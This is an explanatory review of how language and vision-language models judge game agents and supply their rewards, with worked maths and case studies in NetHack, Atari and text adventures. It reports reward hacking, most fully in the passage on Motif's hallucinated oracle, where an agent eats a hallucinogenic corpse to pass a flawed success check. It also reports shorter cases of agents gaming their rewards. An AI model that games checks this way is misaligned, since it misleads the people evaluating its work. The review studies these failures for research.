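# Vision-language models as judges and reward sources for game agents

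## How a model's judgement becomes a reward for a game agent

An agent that learns to play a video game by trial and error needs a signal that separates good play from bad. This signal is usually a number from the game, such as points. It can instead come from a judge, a pretrained model that assesses the play, and the agent trains on that assessment. The judge can be a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The method comes from the training of chat assistants, in which one model compares another model's replies using a written list of principles.

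### Policy and reward in a racing game

In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) trained an agent to drive in Trackmania, a racing game in which a car follows a track between two barriers. The trained part of the agent is its policy, which chooses the next action from what the agent observes. This policy is a neural network that takes the last six frames of the screen and the corresponding key presses, and outputs key presses for the next two frames. A sequence of these observations and actions is called a trajectory.

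Reinforcement learning improves a policy by means of rewards. After each action the agent receives a number, perhaps +1 for moving forward and −10 for hitting a barrier, and the learning algorithm makes actions that lead to high reward more probable. What the algorithm maximises is the return, a sum in which later rewards weigh less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The Trackmania work uses a discount factor γ of 0.99 and twenty frames a second, so a crash 1.5 seconds away still counts 0.74 times as much as an immediate one. A policy can therefore learn to brake before a bend even though braking itself earns no reward.

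Someone has to supply those numbers. The game engine, the program that runs the simulation, holds the car's exact position and speed, but an agent that plays from the screen gets only pictures. Schmid and Frosio say that reading the values from the computer's memory or rebuilding the game is possible but complex. Even when a reward exists, it is often sparse. Kills in the shooter Counter-Strike, for example, are rare, and after each one the algorithm must work out which of the many earlier actions deserve credit. Smaller rewards can be added along the way, but they have to be weighted correctly. A chess program that overvalues captured pawns will collect pawns and lose the game.

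Some tasks have no reward function. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) set four such tasks in Minecraft, an open-ended game of building and survival. Each task had a short description in English, and people assessed the results. *SIMA 2* (2025), on an agent that follows instructions in many 3D games, makes the broader point that designers cannot rely on the game's internal state or hand-written rewards when any instruction may come up in any world.

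### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good play that they could not describe in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned that recognition into a reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better clip or marked the two as equal. Meanwhile, a second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the agent's reward at every step. The people had to assess less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the game.

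The step from choices to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. Let the reward model give clip A a total score $r_A$ and clip B a total score $r_B$, each summed over the steps of the clip. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference between the scores matters. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards before passing them to the agent.

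To fit the scores, the reward model minimises a cross-entropy loss over all the labels:

$$L = -\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)$$

Here μ represents the judge's answer, with 1 for A and 0 for B if the judge picks A, and one half for each if the judge calls a tie. In the example, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Training raises the scores of winning clips, lowers those of losing clips, and brings the scores of tied clips closer together. Because people also make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which limits how much a single mistake can change the scores.

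They tried this on seven Atari games, with about 5,500 human comparisons per game and no access to the score. The agents improved substantially on most of the games. In the driving game Enduro, they did better than an agent trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because the labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons and under an hour of human time.

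The timing of the labels mattered a good deal. When all of them came from the beginning of training, the agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy drifted into play that the early labels did not cover. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

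### Constitutional training of chat models

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced many of the human training labels with labels from a model, called AI feedback. They wanted a chat assistant that avoids harm without simply refusing to engage. They wrote a constitution of 16 principles about harmlessness and had a language model apply them in two phases.

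The first phase is critique and revision. A model trained only for helpfulness gets a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app for it. The model is then given stock instructions to identify what is harmful in its answer and to rewrite it. The new answer advises against the hack as an invasion of privacy and a legal risk. The researchers repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. A racing agent's key presses are hard to rewrite this way, so text games are a more natural place to look for a counterpart.

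In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful prompt. A feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle, and both replies as options A and B. One such principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B become the label μ in the loss above. As in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a reward model then learns from the labels, and the assistant trains against the reward model. Human workers still provided the labels for helpfulness, about 135,000 of them.

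The confidence of the labels affects the result. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% for A separates the two scores by 4.6, while a label of 60% separates them by only 0.4. When Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give extreme replies. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. Crowdworkers found the finished assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels. With too much training, however, it began to answer most hostile prompts by telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", a failure similar to the endless Pong rally.

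Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those of a baseline 71% of the time, and summaries from the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing a human's comparison probability with an AI's, which makes it necessary to check how well the two match and how any mismatch affects the policy. These results are for text, so they do not establish how well AI and human judgements match when judging a car on a track.

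In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Its models still rank possible responses for training, now using this document.

### Three ways to put play in front of a judge

Gameplay, unlike a chat reply, isn't already text, but a text-only language model can judge it from captions that describe what happens in the game at a given moment. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) did this with the dungeon game NetHack, using as captions the messages that the game displays on about 10 to 20% of its screens.

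An embedding model needs no captions. It turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and a sentence into another list of the same length. CLIP, the best-known such model, learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar embeddings. (Some papers count CLIP among the VLMs, although it produces no text.) The reward is a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the embedding $s$ of the current image and the embedding $g$ of a sentence that describes the goal:

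$$r = \frac{s \cdot g}{\|s\| \, \|g\|}$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid on this number alone, describing each pose in a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid reliably learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, but never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

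One of their simpler tests was MountainCar, a small benchmark in which a car must get up a hill. Training failed with the standard line-drawing graphics but succeeded once the researchers added realistic textures. They suspect that abstract pictures differ too much from the photographs CLIP learned from. A game with stylised graphics may therefore need its own embedding model. *MineDojo* (2022) presents one for Minecraft, trained on YouTube videos.

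The remaining option is to ask a VLM about frames or video in ordinary language. Unlike a similarity score, this lets the designer ask as specific a question as they like. Schmid and Frosio asked a VLM whether the car in Trackmania was hitting the side barriers, and took the answer as a probability. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave a VLM two images and asked which was closer to the goal. Some models accept whole clips. According to Google's *Video understanding*, its Gemini models answer questions about a video and can refer to particular moments in it.

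### Scores, preference labels and reward models

A judge can return a score for one moment or a preference label for two. A score can go straight to the agent as a reward. A preference label ranks two moments without giving either a number, so it normally takes a reward model to turn these labels into rewards. Some methods skip the reward model; for example, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a VLM's preferences.

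The extra network is worth adding only if it produces better rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Learning from comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared the options for machine judges across web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and robot control, with no reward from the environment. Only preference labels with a reward model produced useful rewards in every domain. Direct scores came close on the short web tasks but fell well behind in NetHack, and similarity scores did worst overall. The judges were open models from 2024, so the size of the gap may not hold for stronger ones. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision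 Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists noise and the encouragement of unwanted behaviour among the remaining problems with preference-based rewards.

Preference labels can depend on the order in which the judge sees the options. Lee and colleagues found this effect strongest in smaller models. To reduce it, they asked every question twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the answers.

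Designers must also decide how often to query the judge. A thousand hours of play at twenty frames a second is 72 million frames, and sending them all to a large VLM would be slow and expensive. CLIP is small enough to score every step, and Rocamonde and colleagues used it that way. With a larger judge, researchers usually collect a limited number of answers and train a reward model on them, which needs little compute to run at every step. Schmid and Frosio did something similar with recorded human play. They had the VLM annotate every sixth frame in a set of 25,000 and filled in the values between.

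A reward model reduces cost but can lose accuracy as the policy changes, because its labels describe the play of an earlier policy. Lee and colleagues call such a model stale, and the Pong agent is an example of what can result. Their alternative is to drop the reward model and have the judge rate each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. Human evaluators preferred summaries produced this way 60% of the time over those from training with a reward model and a judge of the same size. This need not contradict the finding from NetHack, because a summary is one short output that needs one score, while a game needs a reward for thousands of steps, most of which look alike.

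### How much of the play reaches the judge

The feedback model used by Bai and colleagues received the whole conversation and both replies, as judges of text usually do. It could still misread them or miss a false claim. A judge of gameplay receives only part of the trajectory, in the form of a caption, a camera view or a sample of frames.

How much information a judge misses depends on the input it receives. A judge that reads NetHack messages has no information about the large majority of screens. A camera view leaves out whatever is behind the player. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an image or a sequence of images is enough to tell whether a state is good, but many game tasks do not meet this assumption. Sampling frames can also miss events that happen between them. Schmid and Frosio ask their questions every 0.3 seconds and point out that a car may touch the barrier for only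 a few frames, so a hit can fall between two questions.

Video models do not remove the problem. In September, the technology site tbreak (2026) reported that Gemini's standard processing samples one frame per second by default. At Trackmania's twenty frames a second, that would drop nineteen of every twenty frames. Google has added a mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to inspect and at what speed. This should help with brief events if the model selects the right parts.

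Human judges have the same limit. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots whose standard rewards include a penalty for large forces at the joints. They removed the penalty because nobody can see such forces in a clip. In Qbert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. They suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

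## Motif: a language model judges NetHack messages

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. The player explores randomly generated levels, fights monsters and tries to bring an amulet up from the bottom. If the character dies, the player has to start again. The screen shows the dungeon as a map of letters and symbols, sometimes with a message such as "The door opens." Status lines at the bottom give the character's health, experience and current level. Winning takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, so rewards for distant goals are extremely sparse.

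Motif uses a language model to reward promising events during the game. Klissarov and colleagues reasoned that judging play is often easier than producing it. A judge needs only a rough description of what happened. When they had a language model choose the actions, the agent made no progress, although they concede that more work on the prompts might have helped. Motif broadly follows the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, but has a language model instead of people compare pairs of messages instead of clips.

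### Labelling the messages

To collect messages for the language model to compare, the researchers trained an existing type of agent on the game score for a billion steps, in ten runs, and saved 100 games at every hundred million steps. The saved games therefore range from clumsy to fairly competent play. They contain about ten million observations, from which the researchers drew 500,000 pairs.

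The judge was Llama 2 70B, an open chat model from Meta. The researchers prompted it to describe its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and then name the better one or neither. The default prompt also included one sentence instructing it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest. When the two messages were identical, often because both were empty, they recorded "neither" without querying the model.

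In one published example, the judge compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first message because stairs might allow a deeper descent and a helmet might help in combat. Klissarov and colleagues present this answer as evidence of foresight. The choice is sensible, but the first reason is wrong because the staircase leads up.

The method also depends on the judge model's knowledge of the game. When asked about NetHack, Llama 2 70B accurately described the dungeon, the amulet and permanent death. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older language model, misidentified the game as a first-person shooter.

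### Turning the labels into a reward

The reward model is a small network that reads a message character by character and returns a score. It learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. For a label of "neither", the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sqrt{P(A \succ B)\, P(B \succ A)}$$

which is the earlier loss for a tie. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart. Without this option, the judge would have to pick a winner between an empty message and "It's solid stone.", and the reward model would learn from a guess.

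The judge still makes some errors, such as a tendency to prefer longer messages, which may distort the reward. The researchers therefore put the scores on a common scale and set everything below the median to zero, so that noise among the lower-scoring messages no longer reaches the agent. This also removes information about bad conduct. The lowest-scoring messages include one about kicking a kitten and a prompt to confirm an attack on another character. After the cut, both earn zero like everything else in the lower half, so the agent isn't penalized for kicking the kitten.

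Repetition needs a separate remedy. The reward model reads one message at a time, so it can't tell whether the agent has opened one door or the same door forty times. To prevent the agent from collecting the same reward forever, the researchers divide it by the cube of N, the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m) / N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

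Here $\epsilon$ is the threshold. A message that gives a reward of 2 on its first appearance gives 0.25 on its second and 0.07 on its third. The total reward stays below 2.5 however often the message appears.

Motif worked with a wide range of thresholds, but it failed when the researchers removed the division. The judge favoured messages about armour and weapons, which a human player would want to use. The agent's action set did not let it use them, and it got stuck in endless loops, pursuing goals it could not achieve.

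In the last phase, the agent trains either on the judge's reward alone or on a weighted sum of that reward and the environment's. The policy observes the map and status lines as well as the messages. The reward model stays fixed, even when the agent's play moves away from the games used for labeling.

### Why the judge's reward raised the score

The agent trained on the judge's reward alone reached a higher game score than the agent trained on the score itself. Training on both rewards raised the score further, and the best results came when the two had roughly equal weight. As the weight of the game score grew, performance fell back towards that of the agent trained on the score alone.

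The agents' behaviour explains much of this. New dungeon levels bring points and gold, so the score-trained agent hurried down and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The judge-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained with both rewards used those fighting skills to go deeper, but died sooner.

The judge's reward also arrives early. "The door opens." is among the highest-scoring messages, although opening a door earns no points. The agent gets a reward when it opens the door, so it doesn't have to work out many steps later that the door led to gold. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory. These rewards are close to the output of a value function, which estimates future rewards.

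Klissarov and colleagues tested whether Motif works simply because any reward for producing messages helps the agent explore. They gave every message a value of 1, and this version was not competitive with Motif. They also removed the sentence of guidance from the prompt, so the judge had to infer what good play is. The resulting agent still scored well, but restoring the sentence improved it significantly.

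The judge's reward is not fully independent of the game score, because the messages came from agents that had trained on the score. But the messages evidently don't have to come from excellent play. Motif performed almost as well when the researchers discarded all pairs with an observation from a game that scored above 700 points. Its performance collapsed only when they lowered the limit to 400 points, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs.

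A high score is an imperfect measure of good play because an agent can get one by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters, as Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaestroMotif*, a successor to Motif. The original Motif experiments therefore included four tasks with sparse rewards. In three of them, the agent received a reward of 50 only when it reached the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, respectively. On the two harder versions, the agent trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, while Motif made substantial progress even without the task reward. On the easiest version, Motif learned faster than a standard method that rewards novelty, but finished with a lower success rate.

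The remaining task was to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Motif's agent, when trained on both rewards, succeeded in about 30% of attempts. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

On the third-level task, success rose with the size of the judge, from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions. This pattern may be specific to that generation of models. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with Llama 3.1 in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* and found no significant difference between judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the score and oracle tasks. Once a small model has learned enough about NetHack to sort its messages, a larger one seems to add little on these tasks.

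### Steering by prompt

The prompt serves as a constitution because it specifies what the judge should value. Unlike the chat assistant's list of 16 principles, it is a short instruction that applies to every comparison. When the researchers changed the prompt, they had the judge relabel the same 500,000 pairs, then trained a new reward model and a new agent.

Motif tests three prompts, each for a different character, and compares the resulting agents with one whose prompt had no guidance. The table gives the change in the behaviour that each prompt encouraged, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

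| Prompt | Measure | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Descents | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

All three prompts worked, though the descending prompt had a much smaller effect. One reason may be that this judge never received the status lines, which show the current dungeon level.

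Each prompt also had a prohibition. The combat prompt, for instance, told the judge never to prefer agents that collect any gold or go down the dungeon. The table covers only what the prompts encouraged, so it doesn't show how well the agents respected the prohibitions.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing this with two opposed instructions, one to collect gold without killing monsters and the other to kill monsters without collecting gold. Agents trained with their language-model judge clearly differed in the intended direction. When they replaced the judge with a score for how similar the words of each message were to those of the goal, the two agents behaved almost identically, because both goals mention gold and monsters and the score did not account for negation. On the standard tasks, however, the similarity score matched Motif or came close, so success on them is poor evidence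 that a judge understands its instructions.

A prompt can also change behavior its author had not considered. Under the default prompt, messages about harming pets scored among the lowest. The combat prompt moved "Really attack the little dog?" much higher in the ranking because it called for combat without exempting the player's pet.

The game score, a hand-written reward, gives an agent a reason to kill its pet because the kill earns points and a living pet takes kills from the agent. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on the judge's reward with the default prompt, even though nobody had told the judge to protect pets. The 33.4% figure had a spread of 25 percentage points between runs, so the judge's reward did not reliably stop the agent from killing its pet.

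### The hallucinated oracle

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how their agent found the oracle, they discovered that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, and the character starts to hallucinate.
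3. It looks for another monster and stays peaceful, even if the monster attacks. Normally it would fight.
4. During the hallucination, the game shows that monster as a series of other creatures, such as a yeti.
5. If the agent survives long enough, the game eventually shows the monster as the oracle. The environment detects an oracle beside the agent and marks the task as complete.

The agent passed the environment's success check without finding the oracle, because the check relied on what the nearby character appeared to be. The agent did not fool Llama 2, which had finished labelling messages before this agent began to train and was never asked whether the agent had found the oracle.

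The judge's reward still contributed, since neither reward alone led agents to the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which an agent that optimises several rewards together behaves in unwanted ways, even though each reward alone leads to acceptable behaviour. In their account, the judge's reward gave the agent new capabilities, which it could then use to exploit the task reward. The task reward had far more weight. It was 50 for success, with a weight of 10, while the judge's reward had a weight of 0.1. The judge may even have helped the agent discover the hallucinogen, because two of the highest-scoring messages are prompts about whether to eat a corpse.

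The task reward was flawed from the start, although the name suggests that both rewards were sound until someone combined them. Its check accepted a hallucinated oracle, but the agent trained on that reward alone failed to exploit the flaw because it made no progress at all. The incident can equally be described as an old bug that only a capable agent could reach. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it roughly this way in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 anecdotes. They argue that large pretrained models have not solved the problem of agents gaming their objectives, and can make it worse.

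The trick disappeared when the researchers reworded the judge's prompt, keeping almost the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the judge to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. An agent trained with this version went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. On the score task, the rewording made no significant difference, presumably because there are many ways to earn points.

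The new wording did not mention hallucination or cheating. It changed some of the labels, which changed the reward, and training led to a different strategy. Someone reading the two prompts could not predict which would produce the exploit, so a written constitution is a limited safeguard when another reward is also used.

In an appendix, Klissarov and colleagues correct the success check with a version of the task called oracle-sober, which counts a success only if the character is not hallucinating. Motif with both rewards could still solve this version, but less often than the original. With the judge's reward alone, it did only slightly better than the baselines. The agent could therefore learn the intended task, but the 30% success rate on the original version overstated how well it had learned it.

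The same problem affects the comparison of judges by size. Agents trained with Llama 2 70B as the judge succeeded on the original oracle task much more consistently than those trained with the smaller versions, but this may only mean that they triggered hallucination more reliably. Zheng and colleagues also kept the original task. They acknowledged that agents can hack it but argued that it remains a hard problem with a sparse reward. Their success rates on it should be interpreted with the same caution.

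### What the messages leave out

While the character is hallucinating, the word "Hallu" appears at the bottom of the screen. The policy could use it, but the judge and the reward model received only the message. Most screens have no message, and the messages that do appear can be hard to assess without context. One of Llama 2's published answers ends with the remark that surroundings, inventory and floor level matter in NetHack, and that a description including them would be more useful.

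MaestroMotif gives the judge part of that context. It is designed to produce agents with several distinct skills, and the first experiments showed that messages alone did not provide enough information to reward each skill separately. MaestroMotif therefore adds the dungeon level and experience level, and presents the change over the last 100 steps. The change matters because the same status can follow from opposite events. For example, a hungry character may have just been full, or may have eaten after nearly fainting.

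Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its full level. It fell by a similar amount when the judge saw the statistics but not how they had changed. The experiment measured the performance of the whole system, not the accuracy of individual labels, but it shows that the information given to the judge can matter as much as which judge is used.

MaestroMotif has five skills. The Discoverer explores a level, the Descender looks for stairs down, the Ascender looks for stairs up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B labels pairs of observations, and those labels are used to train a separate reward model. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the code that decides when a skill may start, when it ends and which one comes next. The agent then combines these skills to carry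 out new tasks without further training. The table shows success rates, and the other agents in it trained separately for each task.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Similarity score | Task reward plus game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

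On three longer tasks that chain several goals, MaestroMotif succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time, while Motif, the similarity score, and a language model acting directly never succeeded. One task was to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and then reach Delphi.

Plain Motif had a success rate of 1.7% at Delphi even when its prompt included all of MaestroMotif's guidance, so better prompts alone do not explain the difference. A single reward for a long chain of goals is hard to learn from, however well the judge interprets the request. Separate rewards also let the agent practise the easy skills first, which matters because it can't learn from the Merchant's reward until it can reach a shop.

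Delphi replaces the oracle task in this set because, according to Klissarov and colleagues, a player has to reach Delphi to win the game but doesn't have to interact with the oracle. The change also makes success depend on the agent's location, which a hallucination does not alter.

The prompts in MaestroMotif come closer to a constitution than those in Motif. Each of the five skills has its own aim, but all five prompts tell the judge to refuse, above everything else, to anger the character's god. The Merchant's prompt also warns against stealing from shops. The Ascender's prompt, by contrast, tells the judge to dislike staying on the same level "no matter the consequences". The benchmark measures places reached, goals completed and items handled, so it does not show whether these rules made the agents steal less or anger their god less often.

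### Labelling messages during training

Motif needs a varied collection of play before it can produce a reward. This is hard to get for a new game, because collecting varied play often requires an agent that already has a useful reward. Motif's collection took a billion steps of play by an agent trained on the score, and the labelling could take several days of computing time. Zheng and colleagues removed this stage in ONI, a system in which the judge labels the agent's own messages while the agent trains.

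NetHack runs at about 30,000 steps a second on the hardware used for ONI, far faster than a language model can answer, so ONI doesn't pause training to wait for labels. It puts new messages in a queue, a separate computer labels as many as it can, and training uses whatever labels are available. Over a run of two billion steps, Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the steps. Quadrupling the judge's hardware produced many more labels but no significant improvement, so many of the extra labels were probably redundant.

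Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the judge needs to compare messages. In one version it only marked each message as helpful or unhelpful, and a reward model learned to predict the mark. This version matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still did well. Having the judge compare messages, as in Motif, brought no significant gain. An even simpler version looked up the judge's earlier answer for an identical message and gave no reward for new ones. It performed nearly as well because the early game often repeats the same messages. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the lookup table's performance dropped sharply, while the reward model's held up.

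These results are in tension with the earlier finding that direct scores fell well behind preference labels in NetHack, and with the usual argument for comparisons. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning skills, explains that a language model's direct verdict may detect success reliably but often lacks the nuance to rank one state against many alternatives. ONI's yes-or-no labels lack this nuance, since they give the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a few hundred. The prompt may account for some of their success, because it included four messages with explanations of how to label them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the early part of NetHack contains too little variety for finer distinctions to matter, and they expect comparisons to help more in more varied settings.

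Which messages are labelled can determine whether the method works. In one experiment with comparisons, the researchers removed duplicates, leaving about 70,000 different messages, and the agent failed to learn. They suspect that the blank message caused this. The agent sees it constantly, but without duplicates it appeared in only a small fraction of the comparisons, so the reward model had little evidence for its score. An error on the most common message can harm training even if the reward model is accurate on most others.

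Motif does not automatically transfer to other settings. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) rebuilt it as a baseline, with DeepSeek-R1 70B as the judge. On pairs held back from training, the reward model predicted the judge's preference 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, so it gave the agent no useful guidance. The cause can't be determined from this figure alone. The judge's labels may have been inconsistent, or the small network may have been unable to find in its input what the judge had responded to. A baseline in a paper about another method may also have received less tuning than the original. Still, checking the reward model on held-out pairs takes little effort and can reveal a useless reward before anyone spends days training an agent on it.

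## Judging conduct by written principles in text games

Motif mainly prompted the judge to favour certain achievements, and its experiments measured those. A chat assistant's constitution also limits how the assistant may help. Most judges of game agents score only progress towards a goal, so an agent that buys a key would earn the same reward as one that kills the owner to get it. Text adventures are convenient for judging conduct as well as progress, because the scene and the action are already in words.

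### Moral labels for 25 text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a benchmark from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The player types commands and reads what happens. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months marking morally relevant events in more than 400,000 lines of source code. These labels allow the benchmark to report the harm in any action an agent takes.

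Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. The annotators marked an action as bad if it had a bad aspect under at least one of several ethical traditions, even if something else might justify it, so an agent that steals medicine to save a life would still add 2 to its total.

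The labels also show that the games reward some immoral actions. In solutions written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One scene rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no points for helping an old man.

### A veto on the agent's actions

Hendrycks and colleagues used the labels only for testing. They steered the agent with a separate judge, RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model further trained on short scenarios and their moral labels. This judge had no constitution, so any principles it applied were implicit in its training examples.

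The agent chooses a command in two stages. GPT-2, another language model, proposes commands that fit the scene, and the policy estimates a Q-value for each, which is the return it expects after taking that action. The judge then receives each command as a sentence, such as "I take lamp.", and returns a score $f(a)$ for how immoral it is. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the Q-value drops by 10:

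$$Q'(s,a) = \begin{cases} Q(s,a) - 10 & \text{if } f(a) > \tau \\ Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose stealing the lamp has a Q-value of 6 and walking past it has a Q-value of 2. The penalty lowers the 6 to −4, so the agent walks past. The penalty is large enough to work almost as a veto. Researchers call this policy shaping because it changes the agent's choice directly, without altering the game's reward.

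The judge's input doesn't include the scene, so it can't determine whether the lamp belongs to anyone. It also scores the action before the agent takes it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tried the more usual method of subtracting 0.5 from the reward after an immoral action, which in principle allows the judgment to take the consequences into account. The table compares the two methods, each with either the language model or the benchmark's own labels as the judge. Harm is the total severity of harmful acts towards others in an episode of at most 100 actions.

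| Agent | Harm | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Veto, language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Veto, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's solution | 14.12 | 100% |

The language model's veto reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss in completion. The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, with less harm in 23 of the 25 games, but its own results show 39% and 22 games. The larger figure may come from dividing the difference by the harm with the veto instead of the harm without it. About half of the total reduction came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist, and in Starcross the agent made no progress with or without the veto.

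The veto removed nearly all the harm when it used the true labels, so most of the harm that remained with the judge came from the judge's mistakes. The judge answered only 63.4% of a difficult set of moral questions correctly. The threshold helped contain its errors. When the researchers instead subtracted an amount proportional to the raw score, harm rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the veto improves conduct without sacrificing performance, but the agent completes less than 4% of a game, so it has little performance to lose. The experts' solutions contain few unnecessary immoral acts and still total 14.12, which suggests that finishing these games requires some harm. A perfect veto might therefore stop a capable agent from finishing them.

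Shi, Fang and colleagues, in *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, later objected that a language model's moral awareness is hard to rely on across contexts. Their method instead learns values from a small amount of human feedback. Agents have also continued to play poorly in some later work on the benchmark. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) used a personality classifier to constrain the agent's choices, and in ten of the games, agents of every personality scored no points in more than 90% of attempts.

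### The price of better conduct in MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) has 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions, so the agent does not have to find a valid command. Its labels cover ethical violations such as deception and killing, gains in power such as money or social influence, and losses to other characters' well-being. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues compared several ways of steering an agent in ten of these games. They describe the labels they used as the combined annotations of a group of experts.

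The agents in the table below differ in how they take conduct into account. The "artificial conscience" comes from the original benchmark and applies a penalty like the one in Jiminy Cricket during training. Mujtaba and colleagues instead leave a trained agent as it is and mix its action probabilities with those of a classifier that predicts violations:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

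Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
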